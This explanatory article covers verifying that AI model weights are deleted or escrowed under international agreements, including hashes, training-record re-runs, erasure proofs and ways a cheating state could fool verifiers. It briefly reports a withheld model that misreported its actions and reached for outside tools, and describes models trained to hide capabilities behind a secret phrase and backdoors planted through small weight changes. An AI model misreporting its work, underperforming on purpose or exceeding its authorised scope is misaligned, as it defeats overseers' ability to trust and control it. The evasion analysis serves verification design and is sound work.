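# Verifiable deletion, escrow and international custody of AI model weights

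## What must be shown before a completed model counts as removed

Verifiable deletion of AI model weights is the removal of a trained AI model from use in a way that another party, usually a rival government, can confirm. It would be needed under proposed international limits on AI, which might cap the computing power anyone may use to train one model or ban training for certain abilities. Inspectors would watch data centres for prohibited training runs, but they may discover a run only after it has finished. By then the months of computing and electricity use are over, and the result is a file that fits on a portable drive. Its owner can promise to delete the file, lock it away or hand it to an international body, as the treaty requires. It is an open question whether a government that expects deceit could have good reason to believe the promise, and the answer depends a good deal on what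 the promise has to cover.

### A finished model is a file

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that combines them with the user's input. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over an enormous number of examples, to bring the model's output closer to the desired output. When training stops, the developer saves the final weights to a file. Anyone with that file, the program and enough chips can then run the model without the training data or the thousands of chips used to train it.

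An agreement to delete "the model" has to define which files it covers, because developers usually have several versions. Long training runs suffer hardware failures, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals in order to restart from them. The latest checkpoints differ very little in ability from the final model, so a developer who deletes the final weights but keeps the previous day's checkpoint loses very little. Another version is the base model, which comes from the first and usually longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers also make smaller versions by rounding each weight to fewer digits.

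Unlike most things that treaties have tried to control, a file can be copied without changing the original, however many times it is done. A computer reads the sequence of bits in one place and writes the same sequence in another, so the copy is as good as the original. Copying leaves no gap like the empty place on a rack after a warhead is removed from a store. An operating system may log that somebody opened the file, but the log is another file on the same machine, and the machine's owner can edit it or switch logging off.

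### One terabyte among 1,920

A worked example fixes the sizes. Take a prohibited model with one trillion parameters, each taking up 8 bits, which is one byte. The weights then come to 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). The facility that holds the model has 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and each has 192 gigabytes (GB) of its own memory:

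10,000 × 192 GB = 1,920,000 GB = 1,920 TB

The accelerators' memory could hold 1,920 copies of the model, not counting the disks and ordinary computers around them. One copy fits on six accelerators, so an inspector who checked 9,994 of them and found nothing could still have missed a complete, working model on the remaining six.

These figures are realistic. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 as an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), also has about one trillion parameters. Moonshot rounded most of them to 4 bits, so the download is roughly 0.6 TB, smaller than the example. Shops sell 4 TB portable solid-state drives about the size of a bank card, though thicker. One fits in a pocket and can hold four copies of the example model. Writing a single copy at 1 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, and sending it over a network link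 of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds.

### The prover, the verifier and three tools

Every scheme for removing a model involves two parties. The prover is the state or operator that claims to have deleted the model or handed it over, and the verifier is the state or inspectorate that has to be convinced. A hidden copy is any usable copy of the weights that the prover has not declared.

The verifier's difficulty is that an honest prover and a cheat may produce exactly the same evidence. Probability theory makes this precise. The odds that a verifier should give to "no hidden copy", after seeing some evidence E, are

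odds after = odds before × P(E | no hidden copy) / P(E | hidden copy)

where P(E | …) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the condition after the bar holds. Say the verifier starts out at one to four, thinking deceit four times as likely as honesty. The prover wipes every declared machine in front of inspectors. An honest prover would pass this test, and so would one who had carried a drive out of the building the week before. The fraction is 1 and the odds stay at one to four. Now say the inspectors add a search that would expose three out of four hidden copies and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the fraction is 1 divided by ¼, which is 4, and the odds rise to even. What matters about a method, for a suspicious verifier, is how often a cheat would fail it.

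A government that lets a rival inspect the weights of a powerful model may end up giving the rival the model, which defeats the purpose of removing it. Most schemes therefore rely on cryptographic tools that let one party make claims about a file that others can check without seeing it.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common way to compute one, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the 1 TB file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to construct two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, a 39-digit number.

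A commitment puts the hash to use. The prover computes the hash of the weights, W, usually together with a random number r that stops anyone from testing guesses about the file, and lodges the result with the verifier in advance:

c = hash(r, W)

Months later the prover produces r and W, and the verifier or a trusted machine recomputes the hash and compares it with the earlier one. A match shows that W is the same file the prover committed to originally. It does not show how many copies exist or whether the prover committed to the right file in the first place.

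An encryption key is a secret number, commonly 256 bits long, used to turn a readable file into apparent noise and back again. Without the key, the 1 TB encrypted file is useless, because trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys is infeasible. Somebody therefore has to guard or destroy only the 32-byte key instead of the whole terabyte. But a cheat also has less to hide, because a person can copy 32 bytes onto a slip of paper.

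### Withheld models are still in use

Several AI companies decided in 2026 not to release models they had finished. They withheld these models rather than removing them, though news coverage often described the models as scrapped or cancelled. Withholding a model restricts who may use it, but the weights stay where they were and still work.

The best-known case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had at times misreported its actions, and according to CNA's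 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up a product launch. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, after investigating the cause of the faults and doing further training that rewards correct behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says only that OpenAI hopes to reuse it. Either plan requires OpenAI to keep the base model, which is the most expensive part. This is sensible for a company that wants to repair a faulty product. But under a treaty that banned the model, the prover could get it back with one round of further training on the base model, even after destroying every copy of the final weights.

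Other withheld models have also been in use. In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Its staff still used the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The generated data matters for removal because, if it is used to train later models, some of Model 2's capabilities will remain after its weights are deleted. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes that model as more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Withheld models can also be used outside the company that developed them. When Anthropic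 held back its Mythos Preview model in April because of its hacking abilities, it still gave access to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

By late November the practice was openly disputed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, mostly unnamed, who described arguments at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Neither course would do anything about weights that already exist, and those weights can also do harm from inside a company. An Anthropic spokesperson said on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills attributes that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to unreleased models.

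To an outside verifier, a withheld model and a deleted model look the same, since neither is on sale. But the owner can return the withheld model to service whenever it chooses.

### Four claims

A verifier who is to count a prohibited model as removed has to believe four separate things.

- Identity: the file that the prover surrenders or destroys really is the product of the prohibited run. A cheat could hand over an older or weaker model, or a deliberately damaged one.
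- Removal: this copy, on the machines that the prover has declared, is gone or locked. A cheat could run a deletion command that only erases the file's entry in the directory and leaves the data on the disk.
- Completeness: no other usable copy exists anywhere. "Usable" has to include checkpoints, rounded versions and slightly retrained ones, all of which have different hashes from the declared file and nearly the same abilities.
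- Irreversibility: the prover cannot soon make the model again from what it still has, such as the base model, the training data, the code, the chips and the people who know how.

The removal claim concerns particular machines that an inspector can visit. The identity claim links a file to a past training run. The completeness claim is that no copy remains on any storage device in the world, which makes it the hardest to prove. Even an honest prover may get it wrong if a spy or an employee took a copy without the prover's knowledge.

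Irreversibility is a matter of degree, because a state that has trained a model once can train it again, given time. An agreement therefore has to set a period, and its parties have to judge whether the verifier would notice a retraining attempt within it. Axios reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to release models of similar power within six to 18 months. A prover that had already trained such a model, and had kept its data and notes, would presumably need less time than companies working it out for themselves.

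No single method covers all four claims. The main families divide up as follows.

| Family of methods | Claim it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments, and tests of the surrendered file | Identity | Any other copy |
| Proof of secure erasure: a device shows that its memory is full of the verifier's data and so holds nothing else | Removal | Copies that left the device earlier |
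| Cryptographic erasure: the prover destroys the key to encrypted weights | Removal, for every copy under that key | Unencrypted copies; copies of the key |
| Hardware-bound weights, which run only on particular chips | Removal, and part of completeness | Copies from before the binding; attacks on the chips |
| Escrow: another party stores the weights or keys, with agreed conditions for release or destruction | Removal, by locking | Copies outside the store |
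| Chain of custody (an unbroken record of where the weights have been) and network taps (devices on cables that record or fingerprint traffic) | Completeness | Whatever happened before the record began |
| Controls on chips, data and training after the deletion | Irreversibility | Slow or well-concealed retraining |

Combining methods helps only where it strengthens the weakest claim. Suppose a verifier is 99% sure of identity, 99% sure of removal and 95% sure of irreversibility, but only 60% sure that no hidden copy exists. Confidence that all four hold cannot be higher than 60%. Even if a better wiping procedure raised confidence in removal to 99.99%, that ceiling would stay at 60%.

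## Showing that the surrendered file is the prohibited model

A prover that wants to keep a prohibited model can surrender a decoy, such as a checkpoint from two months before the end of training or the real weights with random noise added. The verifier can learn almost nothing by looking at the terabyte of numbers it receives. The file's length gives the number of parameters, but anyone can fill a file of that length with arbitrary numbers. The verifier has to test whether the file is the prohibited model before the prover deletes it. Otherwise, the prover can wipe the decoy in front of inspectors, destroying the evidence that might have exposed the swap, while the real model survives on another disk.

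A verifier can tie a file to a past training run through a record of the training, a record of the answers the model gave while it was in use, or a measurement of what the model can do. The training record is by far the best evidence, but somebody has to start keeping it before the run begins.

### Records made during training

The idea of having AI chips keep that record comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for policing large training runs. During training, each chip holds part of the weights in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip at random moments, copies that part of the weights to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The firmware stores the hash in memory that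 nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The owner keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and regular full checkpoints. When inspectors read a hash from a chip, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to weights with that hash.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the chips. If an owner has 100,000 chips and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that checking about 60 of them a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. But the logging firmware does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium, with a timeline of one to five years.

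A snapshot taken at a random time will seldom capture the final weights, so the transcript has to show that continuing training from the last snapshot produces the surrendered file. The prover could have fabricated the transcript, so the verifier has to test it.

### Re-running a sample of the training

The verifier picks a segment of the run at random, from one checkpoint to the next. It confirms that both checkpoints match the hashes lodged earlier, loads the first one onto chips it trusts, feeds in the recorded data in the recorded order, and compares the result with the second. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. If the prover has forged a share f of the segments and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of hitting at least one forgery is

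1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 5% and k = 60, this probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If cheating would have required forging 5% of the segments, a verifier that initially put the odds of honesty at one to four would raise them to about five to one after finding all 60 segments clean. If the run has 1,000 segments, the checks repeat 6% of the training.

Cryptographers had the basic idea before anyone applied it to treaties. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) combined hashed training data with sampled transitions between checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) aimed to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and counted a forgery as dishonest only if it took less computing than the real training. That is reasonable for a thief, who gains nothing from a forgery that takes as much computing as training the model, but a state might willingly do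 twice the computing to keep a weapon, and Shavit assumes that it would.

A state can also keep f far below 5% with a "glued" history, which joins the beginning of one genuine run to the end of another so that only the segment containing the join is false. If one segment in 1,000 is false, checking 60 finds it about 6% of the time. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that random re-running is unlikely to catch this and that the verifier needs tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment.

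In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) based such a test on the fact that, for a while after a model has seen a piece of text, it predicts that text slightly better than comparable text it has not seen. Each checkpoint should therefore show a strong trace of the data used just before it and weaker traces of older data. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, saved 18 checkpoints, and joined on a second run after the ninth. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the traces of earlier data stopped there. An attacker can hide the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, each a weighted average of the checkpoints on either side, but these lacked the trace of the data that had supposedly produced them. Sampling 1% of the data in each segment reduced the computation needed for the new tests to 1.3% of that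 used in the original training.

The same work also blocks ways of constructing a false history backwards from the file. A cheat could choose starting weights that are already close to the decoy, or order the data so that each step moves the weights towards it. Choi and colleagues make the prover derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of the data then produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order, so the cheat cannot tune the data to fit them.

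The memory test misses undeclared data that the prover added, because the verifier does not know what to test for. Re-running the affected segment exposes the data, but a modest addition to a few segments would probably escape both checks. The traces also appear fainter near the end of training, when a verifier most needs to tell the final model from a checkpoint from a week earlier. Baker and colleagues describe another attack, in which the "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A re-run would reproduce the same weights perfectly and so would not expose the attack. They propose requiring code with the usual structure of training, in which each update is a simple function of the calculated error, and substituting the verifier's own code for part of the calculation.

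The worst gap here is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The data does not exist before the run starts, so the prover cannot fix its order in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. Developers use reinforcement learning after training the base model, so the stage that made a model prohibited may have the weakest record.

Re-running also cannot detect a transcript that is accurate but ends too early. Suppose a run lasted 100 days and the prover surrenders the checkpoint from day 80, with a transcript that ends on day 80. Every segment is genuine, so f is zero and the verifier finds no fault, however many segments it checks. The verifier needs evidence that training continued after day 80, such as a later snapshot hash that the transcript does not account for, or electricity records that show more computing than the declared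 run required.

### Keeping the weights from the verifier

The prover will not give a rival its checkpoints and data to check. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. Before the check, the verifier holds only hashes of the files. The prover then loads the real files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, runs the tests and releases only the result. A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, could serve the same purpose if both sides trusted the processor.

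The trusted cluster has to be large. If the prohibited run used 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days, repeating 6% of it would take 60,000 chip-days, which is four months on 500 similar chips. The prover would also have to keep its checkpoints until the check was over and then delete them. For the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, 1,000 checkpoints fill at least 1,000 TB.

### Why an honest re-run gives different numbers

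If computers did exact arithmetic, the re-run would either reproduce the logged hash or expose a lie. On real clusters an honest re-run usually gives a different hash, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format, whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1
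65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should come to −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504. Different chips add in different orders. Badash and colleagues ran the same four-term calculation on two models of Nvidia chip and got 0 from one and 0.0020 from the other. Training performs vast numbers of these sums, and each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one, so the results of two training runs increasingly differ even when both are carried out honestly.

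The usual remedy is a tolerance. Choi and colleagues accept a segment if

distance between re-run and logged checkpoint / average distance moved in the segment < ε

where ε is a small number set from the spread among honest repeats. The verifier then no longer asks whether the files are identical, only whether they are close, and a cheat can use the difference. Say ε is 1% and the run has 1,000 segments. A prover that errs by just under 1% in the same direction each time passes every check, and in the simplest case ends up ten segments' worth of movement away from where honest training would have led. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests cannot detect small changes to the weights, which are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular cue. Badash and colleagues warn more generally that nobody has shown that "small enough" differences stay harmless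 when somebody is exploiting them.

Engineers can remove the slack by making training exactly repeatable, but this slows it down. In September 2026 Gensyn, a company that builds tools for distributed AI training, released a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training anyone can repeat to the last bit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team forced every sum into a fixed order, on every chip and between chips, and hashed the state of the model after each step. An auditor can replay any single step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple laptop and check that the hashes match exactly. On 48 Nvidia H100 chips the run was about five times slower than a standard optimised version, by Gensyn's own measurements. That figure excludes the hashing, and the same tables imply a factor of nearly seven when it is included. The team expects to remove almost all of the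 hashing overhead by moving it onto the accelerators.

An earlier Gensyn paper, *Verde* (2025), reported an overhead below 30%, but only for individual large matrix multiplications. Hawkeye does not slow training. It determines exactly how a given Nvidia chip rounds and adds, then reproduces that arithmetic on an ordinary processor. In tests on three generations of chip, it matched every matrix multiplication. This is the main operation in training, but the auditor still has to know the order in which the software and the cluster combined the partial results.

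The record has to exist before anyone knows which run will turn out to be prohibited, so a fivefold slowdown would affect every large permitted run too. Nobody would object if it affected only the prohibited run. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

### Replaying recorded prompts

If a monitor logged some of the prohibited model's prompts and outputs, or hashes of them, while the model was in use, the verifier can run the same prompts through the surrendered file in the trusted cluster and compare the outputs with the log. An older checkpoint or a smaller model would soon produce different text.

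Here too, the genuine model may fail to reproduce its earlier output. Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and rounding can change which token is picked when the choice is close. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes repeated runs in which a fixed model given a fixed input reproduced its earlier output token for token in 16 of 20 cases. This problem is easier to fix than it is in training. Baker and colleagues list six causes, including random seeds, the grouping of requests into batches, and rounding, and find a fairly simple fix for each. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have recently adopted a method of making outputs repeatable.

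The comparison can detect altered weights even when outputs can't be repeated exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used a trusted copy of a model to predict each token with the same random seed as the copy under test. Within 300 tokens, this test could tell whether the tested copy's weights had been rounded to 4 bits, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is never wrong. *DiFR* checked a suspect service against a trusted file, whereas a treaty verifier would check a suspect file against a trusted log, but the comparison is the same.

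Cryptography can remove the need for the trusted cluster. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the prover commits to the weights and then proves that a given output came from them. For Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, an ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds without holding the weights. Producing the proof took about 13.9 hours for one inference, and the proof covered only five of the 163 pieces into which the method divides the calculation. If the five are chosen at random, the check would catch tampering with a single piece about 3% of the time. The proof applies to a version of the model rounded to whole numbers, so the logged answers would have to come from that version.

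The comparison is only as reliable as the log. A prover that controls the logging can run the decoy on monitored machines from the start and the real model on unmonitored ones. It could also train the decoy to reproduce the logged answers. A long log makes that harder, particularly if the verifier picks the prompts at random and compares some of the model's intermediate values, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If the owner never used the prohibited model, there are no logged answers to compare.

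### Measuring ability

Without either kind of record, the verifier can still test the model on problems in mathematics, programming or hacking and compare its score with what a training run of that size should have achieved. The trusted cluster works well for this because it can hide the questions from the prover and release only the score.

A high test score shows that the file is a capable model, but not which one, because the previous day's checkpoint would score about the same. A low score is even weaker evidence. The file may be a decoy, the real model underperforming on purpose, or, as the prover will claim, the result of training that went badly. Choi and colleagues note that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from an auditor who sees only its answers. For instance, a developer could train a model to fail hard questions unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

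One of the tests Shavit lists partly addresses this by training the model further on a task before scoring it, which may bring back a hidden skill. But if the prover has altered the file so thoroughly that the skill is gone, extra training won't recover it, and the verifier sees the same low score as from an honest failure. The prover loses nothing by wrecking the file if it has kept a good copy. Estimates of what the score should have been are too rough to distinguish sabotage from an honest failure because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the trends that relate computing to ability are imprecise.

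### Monitored and covert runs

These methods look quite promising for a monitored run that turned out to break the rules, for example because the model proved more capable than the treaty allows. The hashes date from before the prover had a reason to lie. The verifier can demand the file that completes the logged history, re-run a sample, and replay some prompts, which together give good grounds to believe that the file is the prohibited model.

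If a training run was covert, the verifier has no commitment from before its discovery. The prover can commit to a file afterwards, but it chooses which file. It can even train a weaker decoy from scratch and save every checkpoint. The decoy's training history would be real and re-runs would match it bit for bit, so the prover's only false claim would be that this was the run the inspectors had discovered.

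Physical evidence might contradict that statement. Suppose power records show that the hidden site used a million chip-days, but the decoy's history accounts for only 200,000. The prover can reply that its engineers were inefficient. This is hard to refute because, according to Baker and colleagues, workloads use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's capacity. Gensyn's reproducible run used about 5% of capacity, compared with 27% for the standard version, so a prover could say its code was slow because of the demands of verification. Timing a re-run would show how fast the declared code is, but not whether the site ran that code.

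People are the other source. An insider who wanted to expose a decoy would need to smuggle out only the 64-character hash of the real weights, not the terabyte of weights itself. The trusted cluster could then compare that hash with the hash of the surrendered file. A match would be strong evidence that the surrendered file was the one the insider had seen, but a mismatch would prove less, because the prover could say that the insider had hashed a different checkpoint or made up the hash.

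## Proving that a machine has been wiped

Once the verifier accepts that the file is the prohibited model, the prover has to delete it from every declared machine. An ordinary deletion command is not enough, because the weights stay readable until other data overwrites them. Searching the machine would not prove that they are gone, because inspectors would see its memory only through software that the prover controls, and that software could report free space where the weights are. If the prover had encrypted the weights, even an accurate readout would look like random data.

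A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by leaving no room for the weights. The verifier doesn't have to trust the machine's software, but must know how much data the machine can store.

### Filling the memory and checking it

In the simplest version, the verifier generates as much random data as the machine can hold and sends it over. The machine writes this data over everything else. The verifier then picks a block of memory at random, and the machine has to return the block's contents within a time limit. They repeat this step many times. The data has to be random because a cheat could compress anything with a pattern and use the space saved.

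A cheat that keeps a share d of the memory for hidden weights has to leave out the same share of the random data. Each challenge then has a chance d of landing on a missing block, and guessing the contents of a block of a few kilobytes is hopeless. The chance of passing r challenges is

(1 − d)ʳ

In the running example, the cheat hides a 1 TB model in 1,920 TB of accelerator memory, so d is 1/1,920, or 0.052%. For a 99.9% chance of detection the verifier needs

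r = ln(0.001) / ln(1 − 0.00052) ≈ 13,300 challenges

A cheat that first rounded the weights from 8 bits to 4 would need only half the space. The verifier would then need about 26,500 challenges, which would still take less than half a minute at one millisecond each. Spreading the whole model over all 10,000 accelerators in 100 MB pieces, instead of storing it on six, would not help the cheat as long as the verifier draws its challenges from the whole facility's memory.

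### Proofs for small devices, and two assumptions

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for wireless sensors and other small devices that might carry malware. Earlier checks required a device to compute a checksum of its own program. Attackers could defeat some of these checks by compressing the program to make room for malware, but random data can't be compressed.

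In the basic protocol, the device sends back every bit it received, so the proof holds however much computing power the attacker has. Sending everything twice is slow over a sensor's radio, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short checksum. An ordinary hash wouldn't prove erasure, because the device could compute it as the data arrived, without storing the data. They therefore use a checksum with a key taken from the last few bits of the random data, so the device can't begin the calculation until it has received everything. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest checksum took another 28.

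The verifier can also ask for a checksum of a random sample of blocks. In one example, malware takes up 1% of a device's 5,120 blocks and the verifier checks 512. They give the detection rate as 99.94%, but their formula, the same as the one above, gives about 99.4%.

In this literature, the owner usually wants the device to be clean. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), for instance, considers devices that change hands, where the old owner wants its data erased and the new owner wants any malware removed. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one cheating, which undermines two of Perito and Tsudik's assumptions.

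They assume that the attacker cannot alter the hardware, and remark that without this assumption one could easily prove that software checks are impossible in general. A state could build a server with more memory than it declares and fill only the declared part. Inspectors would have to establish the capacity separately, perhaps by taking apart a random sample of machines and identifying every memory chip.

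The other assumption is that the device gets no help during the test. A machine could forward the random data to a second computer and fetch the right block from it whenever it is challenged. It would then answer every challenge correctly without erasing the weights. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio to prevent this, but a server in a data centre is wired to thousands of others, any of which could store the data.

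### Replacing the bulk data with a seed

Later protocols save bandwidth by sending only a short random number, called a seed, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory. A cheating device could then keep the seed, delete part of the data and recompute each missing block when the verifier asks for it, so the protocol has to make recomputation too slow to be useful.

It does this by making each block depend on others. The designers draw up a graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Every point v has a label, which is the hash of its own number together with the labels of the points p₁ to pₖ whose arrows lead to it:

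label(v) = hash(v, label(p₁), …, label(pₖ))

The seed determines which hash function the device uses. To recover a missing label, a cheating device needs the labels leading to it, and if those are missing too, it has to recover them first. In a well-chosen graph, discarding any sizeable set of labels leaves long chains that the device can only recompute one step at a time.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes weaknesses in early protocols for proving erasure. A 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs needed part of a secret key to stay hidden from the attacker. A 2014 protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias needed the device to be isolated, and its proof guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

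### Timing instead of isolation

Bursuc and colleagues set out to remove the need to isolate the device. They allow it an accomplice with unlimited memory and computing power, and assume only that the accomplice is further from the verifier than the device is. If the verifier allows just enough time for the device to look up a block and respond, an answer relayed from the accomplice arrives too late.

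Their definition treats the cheater as two attackers. The distant one sees all the messages and can rewrite the device's memory before every round, but can't act between a challenge and its answer. The local one has to answer from what is then in memory, and can compute at most q hashes before time runs out. The memory consists of m blocks of w bits each, but the attackers can use at most M bits of it for answering, because they need the rest for the data they are hiding. The security of a protocol is the highest probability with which any such pair can pass all r rounds.

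They first prove that the accomplice gains nothing by changing the device's memory from round to round. The verifier picks each challenge independently, so the memory contents that work best in one round work best in every round, and the chance of passing r rounds is the chance of passing one, raised to the power r. This was not true of an earlier timed protocol, in which challenges depended on previous ones, so a cheater could discard blocks that the verifier could no longer ask about.

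For the version with bulk random data, the bound is very close to the simple formula. They differ because a cheater could store all the data in a slightly compressed form that occasionally gives a wrong answer, instead of discarding whole blocks. The proof allows for this by giving the cheater about one free bit per w-bit block, which replaces d with roughly d − 1/w. With blocks of 256 bits, 1/w is 0.39%, more than the 0.052% that the example model takes up, so the bound is of no practical use. With blocks of 4 KB, 1/w falls to 0.003%, and the verifier needs about 14,100 challenges instead of 13,300.

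For the version with a seed, Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph with two special properties. The device can compute the labels almost entirely within the space they will finally occupy, which matters because any working space is a place that the protocol does not fill. The graph is also "depth-robust". If a cheat stores only some of the m labels that the verifier may ask for, at least as many as are missing can be recovered only by computing a chain of γ hashes. As long as q is smaller than γ, the cheat fails on those, and its chance of passing is at most

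(M / mw)ʳ, plus a negligible term

M/mw is the share of the memory that the cheat uses for answering, so this is (1 − d)ʳ again. The verifier needs 112 rounds to have a 99.9% chance of exposing 6 KB of malware on a device with 100 KB of memory.

This bound applies only to cheats that use the hash function in the intended way and never guess. Bursuc and colleagues consider that restriction plausible, but their bound for unrestricted attackers is much weaker, because it treats each label as if it were shorter by log₂ m + log₂ q bits. The 192 GB memory of one accelerator holds six billion 256-bit labels (m). If a cheat has time for up to 32,768 hashes (q), the reduction is about 47 of the 256 bits. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a cheat that keeps any amount up to nearly a fifth of the memory, and the example model needs only 0.052% of it. This is a gap in the proof rather than a known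 attack, but a government that expects a rival's best cryptographers to try to deceive it has reason to want it closed. Labels longer than about 10 KB would close it for the example model.

The 2024 work was aimed at very small devices. A prototype took 0.25 seconds to fill 32 KB in a simulation on a desktop computer. The authors estimated from Bluetooth experiments that 128 rounds would take about ten seconds.

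### Wiping an AI cluster

In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering company Amodo Design describes its attempt to apply the protocol to AI servers, whose memory is millions of times larger. Amodo's main purpose is to check that a working data centre is running only declared jobs, but a wipe after deletion would work the same way.

Even filling the memory of a modern computer is awkward. The operating system gives each program virtual addresses and controls where the data is physically stored. If memory runs short, it moves data to disk, so a program may appear to have filled the memory when it hasn't. Amodo therefore built the erasing program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux, where it can address the physical memory directly. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive.

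Amodo then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators. A single graph covering 130 GiB of memory would take about 61 hours to compute, because the machine must compute about 2,000 intermediate labels for every one it keeps. Many small graphs are much quicker to compute than one large graph, but a cheat can also recompute a small graph more quickly. Amodo assumed a time limit of 1 millisecond, in which the server's processor can compute 40,900 hashes, and chose graphs in which recovering a missing label takes at least 65,536 hashes. For the accelerators' memory, it used a different hash function that suits them better, so that a cheat would gain little from using one kind of chip to help the other.

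Amodo scaled up the results to estimate that wiping the accelerator and ordinary memory of a GB200 tray, a newer Nvidia server, would take 43 minutes. This estimate replaces one in an earlier version of the post, which left out part of the security requirement.

A limit of 1 ms is cautious for estimating how much a cheat could recompute, but much too long to rule out an accomplice. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in that time, so a computer nearly 100 km away could answer within the limit. To exclude a server in the next rack, the verifier would have to measure much shorter times. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts a read from local memory at 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a fetch from another server at 1 to 2 microseconds. The difference is about ten times the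 timing noise on a carefully tuned connection, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use timing to tell whether data is in an accelerator's own memory or outside the chip, but they present their measurements as indicators, not as proof against a determined cheat.

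For drives, timing can't reveal whether an accomplice is supplying the answers. Cankaya cites an average response time of just under 6 microseconds for a drive that its maker called the fastest for data centres. An accomplice's memory is faster than that, so the accomplice's answer could arrive before the drive could read the same data from its own storage.

Isolation is easier to arrange in a data centre than in a network of wireless sensors. Inspectors can unplug the cables that leave the building and have the operator fill every machine inside at the same time. Otherwise, as Amodo points out, a dishonest operator could move the data from a machine awaiting its wipe to one that has already been wiped. With every machine full, the operator could fake a wipe only with the help of a computer that the inspectors have not found.

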